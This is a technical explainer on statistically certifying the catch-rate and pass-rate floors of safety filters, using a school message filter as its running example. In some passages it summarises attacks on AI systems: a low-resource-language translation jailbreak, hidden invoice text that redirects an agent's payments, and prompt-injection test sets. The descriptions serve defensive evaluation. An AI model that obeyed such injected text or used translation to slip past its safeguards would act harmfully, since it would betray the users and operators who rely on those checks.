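Two mathematical results limit which kinds of equality a classifier can achieve. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a risk score can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have the same base rate of harm or the score predicts perfectly. The first condition is that a given score means the same probability of harm in every group. The second is that the average score of harmful items is the same in every group, and the third is that the average score of harmless items is also the same in every group.

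Chouldechova (2017) proved a related result for yes-or-no decisions. If the base rates differ, a classifier that makes both kinds of error can't have the same precision, missed-harm rate and false-block rate in both groups. This follows from the formula for precision given earlier, which can be rearranged as:

f = c × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

Suppose 1% of messages are harmful in one group and 2% in another. If the filter catches 90% of harmful messages and blocks 1% of harmless ones in both groups, its precision is 47.6% in the first group and 64.7% in the second. To give the second group the same precision as the first without changing its catch rate, the filter would have to block about 2% of that group's harmless messages instead of 1%.

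A filter can still meet a common floor under both results. In this example, both groups meet a catch-rate floor of 90% and a pass-rate floor of 99%, although their base rates differ. The conflict arises only if the filter must also have equal precision across groups or scores that mean the same thing in every group. A requirement can also set a minimum precision, but this is harder to meet where harm is rare. With a base rate of 0.1% and a catch rate of 90%, the filter would need a false-block rate of about 0.09% or less to reach 50% precision.

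The theorems also don't guarantee that a filter can meet the floors. Whether it can depends on how well it separates harmful from harmless messages in each group. A filter that guessed at random would have to flag about 95% of harmless messages to catch 95% of harmful ones.

### Setting a threshold for each group

If the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages but scores one group lower, the operator can give that group its own threshold. Suppose that lowering the threshold for Arabic from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the catch rate from 80% to 92%, but also raises the false-block rate from 0.5% to 2%. The filter now meets the 90% catch-rate floor in Arabic but fails a 99% pass-rate floor, so the new threshold works only if the school can accept a pass-rate floor of 98%.

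Fan and colleagues combine the Neyman-Pearson approach with equal opportunity. Applied to a safety filter, their method looks for the lowest false-block rate that satisfies two limits:

minimise f, subject to m ≤ α and |f_a − f_b| ≤ ε

Here α is the highest missed-harm rate allowed overall. The method uses labelled examples to set a threshold for each group so that both limits hold with high probability. But m is the rate for both groups together, so with α at 5%, the filter at the start of this section would satisfy the first limit even though it missed 32% of Arabic messages. To protect both groups, the school would have to replace m ≤ α with separate limits, m_a ≤ α and m_b ≤ α.

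Separate thresholds require the system to identify the group each message's writer belongs to. Language is usually easy to detect, though students may mix two languages in one sentence. Dialect is harder to detect. A student's ethnicity or sexual orientation usually isn't visible in a message, and the filter usually has no legitimate reason to infer it. A system that guessed these traits would often be wrong and would create sensitive records about children. European Union data protection law allows organisations to process data that reveals such traits only in specific circumstances.

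Either approach can raise problems under discrimination law. Many countries restrict treating people differently because of a protected trait, so a threshold based on ethnicity might be unlawful. Many also restrict neutral rules that put one group at a disadvantage without good justification, which could include a single threshold. A threshold based on language is probably easier to defend, but language can be closely linked to national origin, so the school should take legal advice first.

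Testing needs much less personal information than separate thresholds do. The school can ask speakers of a language or dialect to write test messages, without recording anything about the students who use the filter. Researchers can also translate the same request into several dialects. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of image generators, did this for five varieties of English. The language model used for the translation refused to translate some prompts, especially the most graphic, so an automatically translated test set may lack the worst cases.

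The operator can also improve the classifier for everyone. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes multilingual training data designed to stop its classifier from treating non-Latin script as a sign of danger. For languages where a classifier remains weak, Sabadin and colleagues recommend sending uncertain cases to reviewers who speak the language.

Weak protection in one language can also put speakers of other languages at risk. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages and found that the share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. An attacker can use a translation tool to write in whichever language has the weakest safeguards, so a school that sets no floor for one language weakens protection for everyone.

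### Verified access for professionals

Professionals can prove who they are, so an operator can give them different rules without guessing. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to several of its models with more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes a similar programme for security teams, covering that model and several others. People apply to join both programmes, which base their rules on credentials instead of demographic traits.

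Verified access usually changes which requests the system allows, not just the threshold. Blocking a question about modifying a virus may be correct for a general user but a false block for an approved researcher. Testers therefore need separate labels and floors for verified and general users. Clearly harmful requests still need a high catch-rate floor for verified users, because somebody could steal an account or misuse legitimate access.

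The operator should also count professionals who aren't verified. Suppose 950 legitimate researchers each send one request that the general filter blocks. If 600 of them join the programme and get an answer, the pass rate is 100% for verified researchers but 63% for all 950. The other 350 may include students and independent scientists who can't easily get an institution to vouch for them.

A school can do this more simply because it already knows which accounts belong to staff. A counsellor preparing a lesson on self-harm could ask questions that would raise an alert if they came from a student's account, and the filter could stay just as strict for students.

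## How many labelled examples a floor needs

To check a floor, a tester needs labelled examples from the category or user group it covers, and a small sample can mislead. A filter that misses one self-harm message in five on average will still catch every message in about 11% of ten-message tests. Testers should calculate in advance how many examples they need to make such a lucky pass unlikely.

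### The zero-miss test

In the simplest test, a filter passes only if it catches every harmful example. Let α be the highest missed-harm rate that the floor allows. A filter that misses exactly that share catches one randomly chosen message with probability 1 − α, and n independent messages in a row with probability (1 − α)^n. A worse filter is even less likely to catch them all. If the tester accepts a chance δ of passing a filter that breaks the limit, the test needs enough examples that

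(1 − α)^n ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

With α and δ both at 5%, n must be at least 58.4, so the test needs 59 messages. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020) reach the same minimum in *Neyman-Pearson classification* and cite a commonly used lung cancer dataset that falls short of it, since only 31 of its 181 patients have the rarer of its two cancers.

The confidence level is 1 − δ, or 95% here, which means a filter that breaks the limit would pass at most 5% of such tests. A filter that passed doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of meeting the floor, because that chance also depends on how good the filter was likely to be before the test.

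A tester can also allow some misses by using a larger sample. The table shows how many harmful examples each version of the test requires at 95% confidence.

| Missed-harm limit | No misses allowed | One miss allowed | Two misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

The tester has to choose between the 59-message and 93-message tests before seeing any results. Suppose a tester starts with 59 messages, finds one miss, and adds 34 more in the hope of passing the 93-message test. A filter with a true miss rate of 5% would then pass about 7.5% of the time overall, instead of 5%.

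### The general case

The Clopper-Pearson bound works for any number of misses. If a filter misses k of n harmful examples, the upper bound U is the missed-harm rate at which k or fewer misses would occur with probability δ:

Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(n, i) × U^i × (1 − U)^(n − i) = δ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i messages out of n. The filter passes if U is no higher than α. With no misses, the formula reduces to (1 − U)^n = δ, which is the zero-miss test. A spreadsheet can calculate U with BETA.INV(1 − δ, k + 1, n − k).

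If the school's filter misses 3 of 100 self-harm messages, its measured catch rate is 97%, but U is 7.6%. The test therefore shows a catch rate of at least 92.4%, which isn't enough for a 95% floor. Calculating this bound requires both the number of misses and the number of messages tested, so a supplier should report both. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public documents on advanced AI models and found only one result that gave both exact counts for a harm rate.

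### Good filters can fail

A test's power is the chance that a filter meeting the floor will pass. The zero-miss test has low power unless the filter is much better than the floor requires. The table compares three tests of a 95% catch-rate floor, all at 95% confidence.

| True missed-harm rate | 59 examples, no misses | 93 examples, up to one miss | 234 examples, up to six misses |
|---|---|---|---|
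| 0.5% | 74% pass | 92% pass | over 99% pass |
| 1% | 55% pass | 76% pass | 99% pass |
| 2% | 30% pass | 44% pass | 81% pass |
| 5% | 5% pass | 5% pass | 5% pass |

A filter that misses 2% of self-harm messages is well within the limit, but it fails the 59-message test about 70% of the time. It passes the 234-message test about 81% of the time, and that test is no more likely to pass a bad filter.

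In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) make a case for allowing no misses when testing software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. They argue that an allowance for misses confuses tolerance for the software's errors with tolerance for bad test examples. They would rather clean up the test set and demand a perfect result. But one odd example can then have a large effect. In their simulation, a single outlier among 600 under-age customers pushed the age threshold to 26.9, higher than the 25.1 needed for a separate set of 1,500.

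Their argument depends partly on testing being cheap and easy to repeat. Self-harm messages are scarce at the school, and one wrong label could make a good filter fail, so a test that allows a few misses is probably better there. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also warn that choosing the threshold after the test can make the results look too good. The tests in this section assume the operator chose the threshold before testing.

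Showing that a new filter is better than the old one takes far more examples than checking a floor. Kaur calculates that a tester would need about 3,679 examples for each filter to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the error rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Failing to prove a floor and proving a failure

A filter that doesn't pass may still meet the floor. Patel and Jung (2026) therefore distinguish three outcomes in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, a study of how self-driving cars detect objects. In addition to the upper bound, U, they calculate a lower bound, L, which is the lowest error rate reasonably consistent with the results. The system meets the limit if U is at or below it and exceeds the limit if L is above it. Otherwise, the result is "not determined".

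For a 5% missed-harm limit and 59 self-harm messages, with 95% confidence in either verdict, the outcomes are:

| Misses in 59 messages | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | Shown to meet the floor |
| 1 to 6 | Not determined |
| 7 or more | Shown to fail the floor |

A school could reasonably refuse to launch a filter after two misses, because the supplier hasn't proved that the filter meets the floor. But the school couldn't use the same result to prove that the supplier had broken a contract. More labelled examples would narrow the range of miss rates that prove neither that the filter meets the floor nor that it fails to.

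### Why near-duplicates count for less

All these calculations assume that the examples are independent. Ten messages from one student's conversation are likely to be similar, so a filter that catches one will probably catch the others. When Patel and Jung treated every frame from a car's sensor as independent, 168 of 240 tests showed either that the system met the limit or that it exceeded it, but only 5 did when they counted each continuous recording as one example.

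Kaur gives a rough correction for test prompts that come in families, such as several rewordings of one request:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If a tester writes ten versions of each of six messages and ρ is 0.1, the resulting 60 messages count as only about 32 independent ones. That is too few for the 59-message test, even if the filter catches them all. The school can avoid most of the problem by taking one message per student.

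### Testing many cells at once

A cell is a harm category, a user group or a combination of the two, such as self-harm messages in Arabic. Five categories in four languages make 20 cells. Whether each cell needs a stricter test depends on how the school will use the results.

If the school will launch the filter only when every cell passes, each cell can keep the ordinary 95% test. A filter that fails the floor in one cell can be wrongly accepted only if it passes that cell's test, which happens at most 5% of the time. Further failing cells can't raise that limit. Berger proved the general result in 1982, as *Familial inference* (2022) explains. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg apply it at Spotify to measures that must not get much worse when the company changes its product. Under this rule, if all 20 cells pass,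 the school can say with 95% confidence that all 20 floors hold.

The school needs a correction if it will act on individual passes, such as by switching the filter on only in the cells that passed. If the filter truly misses slightly more than 5% in all 20 cells, each cell has almost a 5% chance of passing the 59-message test, and there is about a 63% chance that at least one passes wrongly. The same problem arises in drug trials that can succeed on any of several outcomes. Draft guidance from the FDA, the American medicines regulator, puts the chance of a false success at about 40% when ten independent outcomes are each tested at the 5% level.

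A Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of cells. With 20 cells, δ falls from 5% to 0.25% in each, and the zero-miss test requires 117 examples per cell instead of 59 for a 5% limit, or 597 instead of 299 for a 1% limit. The school can then be 95% confident that every cell marked as passing meets its floor.

Choosing the best of several candidates needs the same correction, because a supplier who tests 20 versions of a bad filter has 20 chances to pass by luck. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, divided δ by 20 when they tested 20 sets of instructions for a language model acting as a filter. In 4 of 12 settings, none of the 20 passed, even though the test sets contained 149 or 903 attacks. A supplier who keeps retesting one filter on new messages also gets extra chances, so the correction should count those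 attempts too.

The all-must-pass rule needs no correction for wrong acceptances, but it makes good filters more likely to fail. A filter that misses 1% of harmful messages in every cell has a 55% chance of passing one 59-message test that allows no misses, but only about a 7 in a million chance of passing 20 independent ones. Testing 234 messages per cell and allowing up to six misses raises the chance of passing all 20 to about 82%, but requires 4,680 harmful examples instead of 1,180.

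### What the labels cost

Only 50 of the school's 100,000 daily messages concern self-harm, or one in 2,000. To find 59 by random sampling, staff would have to label about 118,000 messages on average, which would take around 980 hours at 30 seconds per message. Because a sample of that size might contain fewer than 59, they would have to label about 144,000 to be 95% sure of finding enough.

Staff can't save time by labelling only the messages the filter flagged, because that sample would contain no misses. Other sampling methods can reduce the work, but they need extra safeguards.

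Pass-rate floors take much less labelling to test on ordinary traffic because 99% of messages are harmless. Staff would find 299 harmless messages by labelling about 302. The school's filter actually blocks 1% of harmless messages, so it would almost certainly fail a zero-error test of a 99% floor. It could realistically be shown to meet a 98% floor, since a test on about 1,000 harmless messages would give it a better than 80% chance of passing. Labelling them would take a little over eight hours.

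Harmless messages that resemble a harm are rarer. Classes reading *Romeo and Juliet* send 200 of them a day, and staff would have to label about 29,500 random messages to find 59. Ready-made test sets avoid this search but are often small. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, so blocking none of them shows only that a filter's false-block rate on such prompts is below about 1.2%. Blocking none of the 25 prompts of one type in the XSB set shows only that the rate for that type is below 11.3%.

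### Which floors are provable

The table below applies to both missed-harm and false-block limits. The third column gives the number of examples needed per cell if the school tests 20 cells and will act on individual passes. The fourth gives the highest true error rate at which a filter has an 80% chance of passing the uncorrected zero-error test. If the filter's error rate is likely to be higher than that, the school needs a larger test that allows some errors, or a looser floor.

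The last three columns show roughly how many random messages staff must label for one uncorrected test on the school's harmless messages (99% of traffic), all its harmful messages (1%) and its self-harm messages (0.05%), respectively. For any other group, the total is the number of examples needed divided by the group's share of traffic. The school can prove in practice that the filter meets a floor if staff can label enough messages and the filter is good enough to pass.

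| Error limit | Examples with no errors | Examples per cell, 20-cell correction | True error rate for an 80% chance of passing | Labels if 99% of traffic | Labels if 1% of traffic | Labels if 0.05% of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 57 | 0.77% | 29 | 2,900 | 58,000 |
| 5% | 59 | 117 | 0.38% | 60 | 5,900 | 118,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 597 | 0.07% | 302 | 29,900 | 598,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,989 | 0.007% | 3,025 | 299,500 | 5,990,000 |

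## Choosing a threshold that meets the floor

Suppose the school wants its filter to catch at least 95% of harmful messages. Staff have labelled a calibration set of 100 harmful messages that were not used to train the filter. The six lowest scores are 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.29, 0.31 and 0.34. A threshold of 0.34 meets the floor on this set, since it misses only the five messages that score below it, or 5%. But a threshold chosen this way has a true missed-harm rate above 5% about 62% of the time.

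To see why, let c be the score below which exactly 5% of all harmful messages fall. The school doesn't know c, and its threshold breaks the limit if the threshold is higher than c. The threshold is higher than c whenever five or fewer of the 100 calibration messages score below c. Each message has a 5% chance of scoring below c, so five do on average, and five or fewer do in 62% of samples.

Tong, Feng and Li demonstrated the problem in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), using 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 examples each. For each dataset, they chose the threshold that just met a 5% error limit on that data, but only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate within the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better. With larger samples, classifiers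 that exceed the limit typically do so by less, but the chance of exceeding it stays near one half.

### The umbrella algorithm

Tong, Feng and Li's solution is the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which works with any classifier that produces a score. It leaves a safety margin and calculates how large that margin has to be. With a missed harm as the error to control, it has four steps:

1. Set aside n harmful examples that played no part in training, and score them.
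2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each possible number of misses m, calculate the chance that a threshold with m misses on these examples breaks the limit α.
4. Take the largest m for which that chance is at most δ, and set the threshold at the score ranked m + 1.

The chance in step 3 is the probability that m or fewer of the n examples score below c:

Σ (from i = 0 to m) C(n, i) × α^i × (1 − α)^(n − i)

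For the school's 100 messages and a 5% limit, the results are:

| Misses among the 100 | Threshold | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Average true missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.6% | 0.99% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 3.7% | 1.98% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 11.8% | 2.97% |
| 3 | 0.29 | 25.8% | 3.96% |
| 4 | 0.31 | 43.6% | 4.95% |
| 5 | 0.34 | 61.6% | 5.94% |

At 95% confidence the school can allow only one miss, so the threshold is 0.20. The calculation is the same as for a Clopper-Pearson bound. It remains valid even though the same messages determine the threshold, because the permitted number of misses depends only on n, α and δ, and so is set before anybody looks at the scores.

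The guarantee holds however bad the classifier is, though the threshold for a useless one will block nearly everything. But the guarantee requires independent examples from the same kind of traffic that the filter will face.

The margin causes more false blocks for the school. Suppose a threshold of 0.20 misses 2% of harmful messages and blocks 6% of harmless ones, or 5,940 a day. A threshold of 0.30 would miss 4%, which still meets the floor, and would block only 2,970 harmless messages a day. The school can't establish with 100 examples that 0.30 meets the floor. With 1,000, the algorithm would allow 38 misses and the threshold would end up close to 0.30.

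If the developer is also training the classifier, the algorithm uses half of the harmful examples for training and half to set the threshold. A school that buys a finished filter can use all of them to set the threshold. In a later paper on sample sizes, Tong and colleagues developed a version for samples below the 59-example minimum. This version has no minimum sample size, but its guarantee depends on the assumption that the data follow bell-shaped distributions, which a school would find hard to check for a language model's scores.

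Some developers set the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful example. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) calls this a pessimistic threshold and says it guarantees no misses on the observed data. For new messages, the protection depends on the number of known harmful examples. With 100, the school could be 95% confident of missing no more than about 3% of harmful messages, but with ten the limit would be about 26%.

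### Controlling the average error

Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise and needs fewer examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that a threshold keeps the expected error within a limit α if it satisfies a simple rule. For missed harms, with m misses among n calibration examples, the rule is:

(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

Suppose the filter misses m of n harmful examples. A new harmful message is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores, and the filter misses it if it ranks in the lowest m + 1, so the chance of a miss is (m + 1)/(n + 1). With 100 examples and a 5% limit, the rule allows four misses, because 5/101 is 4.95%. The school's threshold would be 0.31 instead of 0.20. The method needs at least 19 examples to meet a 5% limit.

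The 4.95% is an average over many possible calibration sets, and a school has only one. Suppose a supplier sets up the filter in 1,000 similar schools, each calibrated on its own 100 messages. The average missed-harm rate across the schools would be just under 5%, but about 436 schools would have a rate above 5%, including about 100 with a rate above 7.8%.

Experiments show the same spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues used 1,000 medical images for calibration to limit the share of polyp tissue that a model missed to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many splits were above the limit. *RetinaGuard* (2026), a system that decides which eye-screening cases to refer, had an unsafe automatic decision rate of 5.5% on one split, against a 5% target. Over repeated splits, the rate averaged 4.9%, but it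 was 6.9% or more on one split in ten.

A supplier that cares about total harm across many customers may find the average good enough. But a floor in one school's contract is a promise about that school's filter, so the umbrella algorithm fits it better.

Conformal risk control also requires that the error never rise as the setting becomes stricter. Missed harms satisfy this condition, since lowering the threshold never adds a miss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that without it the error can exceed the limit by almost any amount. The condition also assumes that only one setting is being tuned. *CARE* (2026), a system that checks medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for invented statements, where it tunes one threshold. For omissions it has to choose two settings together, so it uses Learn then Test instead.

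### Testing several limits at once

*Learn then Test* (2021) applies a statistical test to each candidate setting. The operator lists the candidates in advance and calculates a p-value for each, which is the chance of seeing so few errors if the true error rate were at the limit. After correcting for the number of candidates, the operator can safely use any setting that passes, and can choose the one that blocks the fewest harmless messages.

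If there are several limits, a candidate has to pass the test for each. Suppose the school wants to miss at most 5% of harmful messages and block at most 5% of harmless ones. It has 1,000 labelled harmful messages and 3,000 harmless ones, and it compares three thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful missed, of 1,000 | p-value | Harmless blocked, of 3,000 | p-value | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
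| 0.20 | 20 | under 0.01% | 180 | over 99% | No |
| 0.25 | 30 | 0.13% | 120 | 0.55% | Yes |
| 0.30 | 40 | 8.1% | 90 | under 0.01% | No |

With three candidate thresholds, a Bonferroni correction lowers the cut-off for each p-value from 5% to 1.67%. Only the threshold of 0.25 passes. The school doesn't need a further correction for having two limits, because a threshold that breaks one limit can be accepted only if it passes the test for that limit.

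With hundreds of candidates, the correction makes each test much harder to pass. Operators can avoid it by fixing an order in advance, testing each candidate at the full 5%, and stopping at the first failure. The order then matters a great deal, because if the school started with 0.20, it would stop there and never test 0.25.

The choice of test matters as well. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) writes out the procedure with a p-value based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any error measured between 0 and 1:

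p = e^(−2n(α − observed error)²)

For 30 misses in 1,000 and a 5% limit, this gives 45%, while the exact binomial calculation in the table gives 0.13%. A filter either misses a message or catches it, so the school should use the exact calculation. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports a smaller but similar effect in 716 combinations of model, dataset and scoring method. At strict limits, a Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them, a bound that accounts for variance certified 72, and a method based on sequential betting certified 80.

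### Calibrating each category

If the filter produces a separate score for each harm category, the school can run the umbrella algorithm once per category. Tong, Feng and Li sketch this for tumours, with one threshold for the most dangerous type and another for a less dangerous one.

Each threshold has up to a 5% chance of breaking its limit, so with five categories, the chance that at least one does can reach 23% if the samples are independent. The all-must-pass rule doesn't remove the need for a correction here, because calibration produces a threshold for every category rather than a pass or a fail. To be 95% confident in all five thresholds together, the school has to set δ at 1% for each, which raises the minimum from 59 harmful examples per category to 90.

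A filter with a single score and threshold is simpler. The school can calculate a threshold for each category at 95% confidence and use the lowest. This needs no correction, because the shared threshold can break a limit only if it is too high for the category that needs the lowest one, and the calculation for that category already limits the chance of that to 5%. But the hardest category then determines how many harmless messages the filter blocks.

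Pooling all the harmful examples would require fewer labels, but the guarantee would only cover the pool as a whole. If a category makes up a share p of the pool, a pooled limit of α allows an error rate of up to α / p in that category. Self-harm makes up 5% of the school's harmful messages, so a pooled 5% limit would allow an error rate of up to 100% on them.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, tested this on AI agents that send emails and make payments. An attacker may hide text in an invoice to change the account the agent pays. Each field in the agent's instructions to its tools has a role, such as "target" for the account or "content" for the body of an email. The researchers compared one limit on violations across all fields with a separate limit for each role. A violation was a field that an attacker had changed and the safeguard let through.

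Target fields made up about 12% of all fields, so a 1% limit pooled across all fields could allow violations in about 8% of target fields. In one benchmark, a pooled limit of 10% kept the overall violation rate at 2.9%, but the safeguard let through every attacked target field. With a separate 1% limit for target fields, their violation rate was between 0% and 0.3% across six models.

These percentages count all target fields, including those that nobody attacked, so they aren't quite missed-harm rates. The difference is small in these benchmarks, where 85–94% of target fields were attacked, but in ordinary traffic a low violation rate could mean that attacks were rare. The school should calibrate on harmful examples only, as Rahman and colleagues also describe.

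Separate limits made the agents much less useful. When the safeguard rejected flagged instructions, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks under separate limits, compared with 27.4% under a pooled limit and 35.1% with no safeguard. Restoring flagged fields to a trusted value instead raised the figure for separate limits to 25.2%. The researchers estimated these figures from recordings, so the agents had no chance to recover from a block. Their detector was also fairly weak, with an AUROC of 0.71, and a better one would interfere less.

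Rare roles remained a problem because, with n examples, the conformal rule can't support a limit below 1 / (n + 1). Fields containing passwords and other credentials appeared between 0 and 22 times in each calibration set, and even 22 examples can't support a limit below 4.3%. Rahman and colleagues therefore pooled credentials with two other high-risk roles. They observed no credential violations, but acknowledged that the guarantee covers the pool and not credentials alone. A school that pools self-harm with threats of violence should likewise say that its guarantee covers the two combined, not each one separately.

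### Filters that give no score

Some filters are general-purpose language models that follow written instructions and output only "block" or "allow". They have no threshold to adjust, so the operator has to change the instructions. Jawad and colleagues tested two ways to find instructions that keep the missed-attack rate within a limit while letting through as many harmless messages as possible.

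In certified prompt search (CPS), a language model writes 20 sets of instructions from training data. The operator tests all 20 on separate labelled examples, using Learn then Test with a Bonferroni correction, then chooses the set with the highest pass rate among those that meet the limit. If none meets it, CPS returns nothing.

The second method, CRISP, repeatedly rewrites the instructions in response to test results. In each of up to 20 rounds, it rewrites the best instructions that meet the limit so that they block fewer harmless messages, and the most promising instructions that don't meet it so that they catch more attacks. Ordinarily this would invalidate the guarantee, because the instructions would gradually adapt to the reserved test examples. CRISP therefore limits the information the search receives about those examples. It first estimates the missed-attack rate on the training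 data and rejects instructions if that estimate is too high. For the rest, it uses the reserved examples mainly to confirm the estimate. If the estimate was too optimistic, CRISP releases only a rounded result. Each such failure uses up part of a budget, and the search stops when the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues used four datasets. BIPIA contains attacks hidden in documents, and Deepset contains attacks in users' own messages. The other two cover answers that leak confidential instructions or personal information. The table shows the results for BIPIA and Deepset at 90% confidence. Each cell gives the missed-attack rate and then the pass rate on separate test data.

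| Judge and dataset | CPS, 10% limit | CPS, 20% limit | CPS, 30% limit | CRISP, 10% limit | CRISP, 20% limit | CRISP, 30% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, BIPIA | 6%, 84% | 12%, 86% | 25%, 88% | 2%, 58% | 11%, 86% | 20%, 86% |
| GPT-4o mini, Deepset | None found | 5%, 97% | 16%, 96% | 2%, 83% | 13%, 95% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, BIPIA | None found | None found | 17%, 86% | 1%, 78% | 14%, 85% | 18%, 89% |
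| GPT-5.4 mini, Deepset | None found | 9%, 99% | 15%, 100% | 4%, 94% | 5%, 99% | 9%, 100% |

Every result is within its limit. The search made a large difference, since the original instructions missed 60% of BIPIA attacks with GPT-4o mini and 38% with GPT-5.4 mini. On the two datasets of leaked information, both methods also stayed within 30%, the only limit tested there.

Three of CPS's four failures were at the 10% limit. The size of the test set partly explains why CPS failed on Deepset. With 149 attacks and a correction for 20 candidates, instructions could miss at most five attacks to meet a 10% limit and only one to meet a 5% limit. CRISP found acceptable instructions in all twelve settings, though its pass rate on BIPIA with GPT-4o mini fell to 58% at the strictest limit.

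CRISP was also stricter than necessary. When the researchers repeated the BIPIA experiment on 50 random splits, CRISP found instructions in 49 of them at the 20% limit and in all 50 at the 30% limit. All met their limits on the test data, but the average missed-attack rates were only 9% and 15%. Some of that margin probably came from more false alarms on harmless messages.

All these limits are loose for a school, and the guarantee doesn't cover attackers who try repeatedly. Jawad and colleagues also leave open how to handle policies with several harm categories and how to control missed attacks and false blocks together, both of which matter for separate floors. CPS could be extended to both problems by testing each set of instructions against every limit, as in the threshold example above. This would need labelled examples for every category, and CPS would probably fail more often with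 several limits, since it already failed in a third of the settings with one.

### Checking the pass rate

The umbrella algorithm limits only one kind of error, so once it has set the threshold, staff have to measure the pass rate at that threshold on a sample of harmless messages. An ordinary test is valid here because the algorithm used only harmful examples to set the threshold.

With the threshold at 0.20, the filter would block about 60 of 1,000 harmless messages. The upper bound on its false-block rate would be about 7.4%, so the school could show a pass rate of at least 92.6%. The filter would clearly fail a 99% floor. If the school uses 95% confidence for each error rate, it can be at least 90% confident that both limits hold. To be 95% confident in both, it could use 97.5% for each, but then it could allow no misses among its 100 harmful examples, and the threshold would drop to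 0.12.

Sometimes the feasible set, the set of thresholds that pass every test, is empty. The classifier may be too weak, as the school's filter is for floors of 95% and 99%, in which case more labels would not help. If the pass-rate floor were 96%, a threshold of 0.30 would meet both floors, since it misses 4% and blocks 3%. An empty set would then mean that the school had too few labels to show that the threshold meets them. Staff can usually tell the two cases apart from the measured rates. If some threshold meets both floors on the sample but fails the tests, more labels may help.

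If no threshold qualifies, the operator shouldn't use the one that came closest, because that threshold has no guarantee for the limit it failed. The operator can instead collect more labels or use one of the remedies described earlier, such as a better classifier or a review band.

### Sending the middle band to a person

A review band needs two thresholds. The filter blocks content that scores above the upper one and allows content that scores below the lower one. The audit *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for commercial moderation services, where a person sees only content close to the threshold.

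The school can set the lower threshold with the umbrella algorithm on harmful examples. It can set the upper one by running the same algorithm in reverse on harmless examples, starting from the highest scores. If the upper threshold is at or below the lower one, any threshold between them meets both floors and the school doesn't need a band. Otherwise, the gap between them is the band.

Labelling more harmful messages makes the band narrower. Suppose the upper threshold is 0.50 and reviewers spend 30 seconds on each message. With 100 harmful examples, the lower threshold is 0.20 and reviewers receive about 5,030 messages a day, which would take 42 hours to read. With 1,000 examples, the lower threshold is close to 0.30 and they receive about 2,040, which would take 17 hours. The extra 900 examples would save about 25 hours of reading every day.

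Even 17 hours of review may be more than the staff can manage. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calculates a team's review capacity as the number of moderators times their hourly rate times their hours, divided by the number of people who check each message. Two staff members who each review 120 messages an hour for two hours a day can check 480 messages, or 0.48% of the school's traffic. They could not review every message in the band, even though both thresholds are valid.

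Reviewers also make mistakes. Of the 1,000 harmful messages a day, 40 score below 0.30 and 60 fall between 0.30 and 0.50. If reviewers miss 10% of those 60, the system misses 46 in total and still meets the 95% floor. If they miss 20%, it misses 52 and falls below the floor.

*Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) presents a method that sets both thresholds together and guarantees both error limits with a chosen confidence. It searches all pairs of thresholds without correcting for the number of pairs. In one simulation, the average scores of the two classes were two standard deviations apart and both error limits were 10%. The method left 42.2% of cases undecided. Learn then Test left 42.6% undecided with a fixed testing order and 69.2% with a correction for multiple candidates, while a rule based on the true distributions left 19.4%. When the classes were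 three standard deviations apart, the new method left 1.7% undecided. Improving the classifier can therefore save more review time than improving how the thresholds are set.

The same simulations included an earlier method that matched both limits on the sample, with no margin. It left fewer cases undecided but broke at least one limit in 49.5–77.3% of runs, compared with at most 0.5% for Rava and Gang's method.

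Their limits count errors only among messages the filter decides itself. Suppose a filter blocks 50 of 1,000 harmful messages, allows 50, and sends 900 to reviewers. It lets through 5% of all harmful messages, but 50% of those it decided itself. The first rate measures how much harmful content gets through without review, and the second measures how reliable the automatic decisions are. A requirement for a filter with a review band has to specify which rate it limits, and should also limit the share of messages sent for review.

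Kotte's formula gives the smallest possible amount of referral when the limit applies only to decided messages. If a filter's error rate without referral is μ and the limit is α, it must refer at least this share:

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

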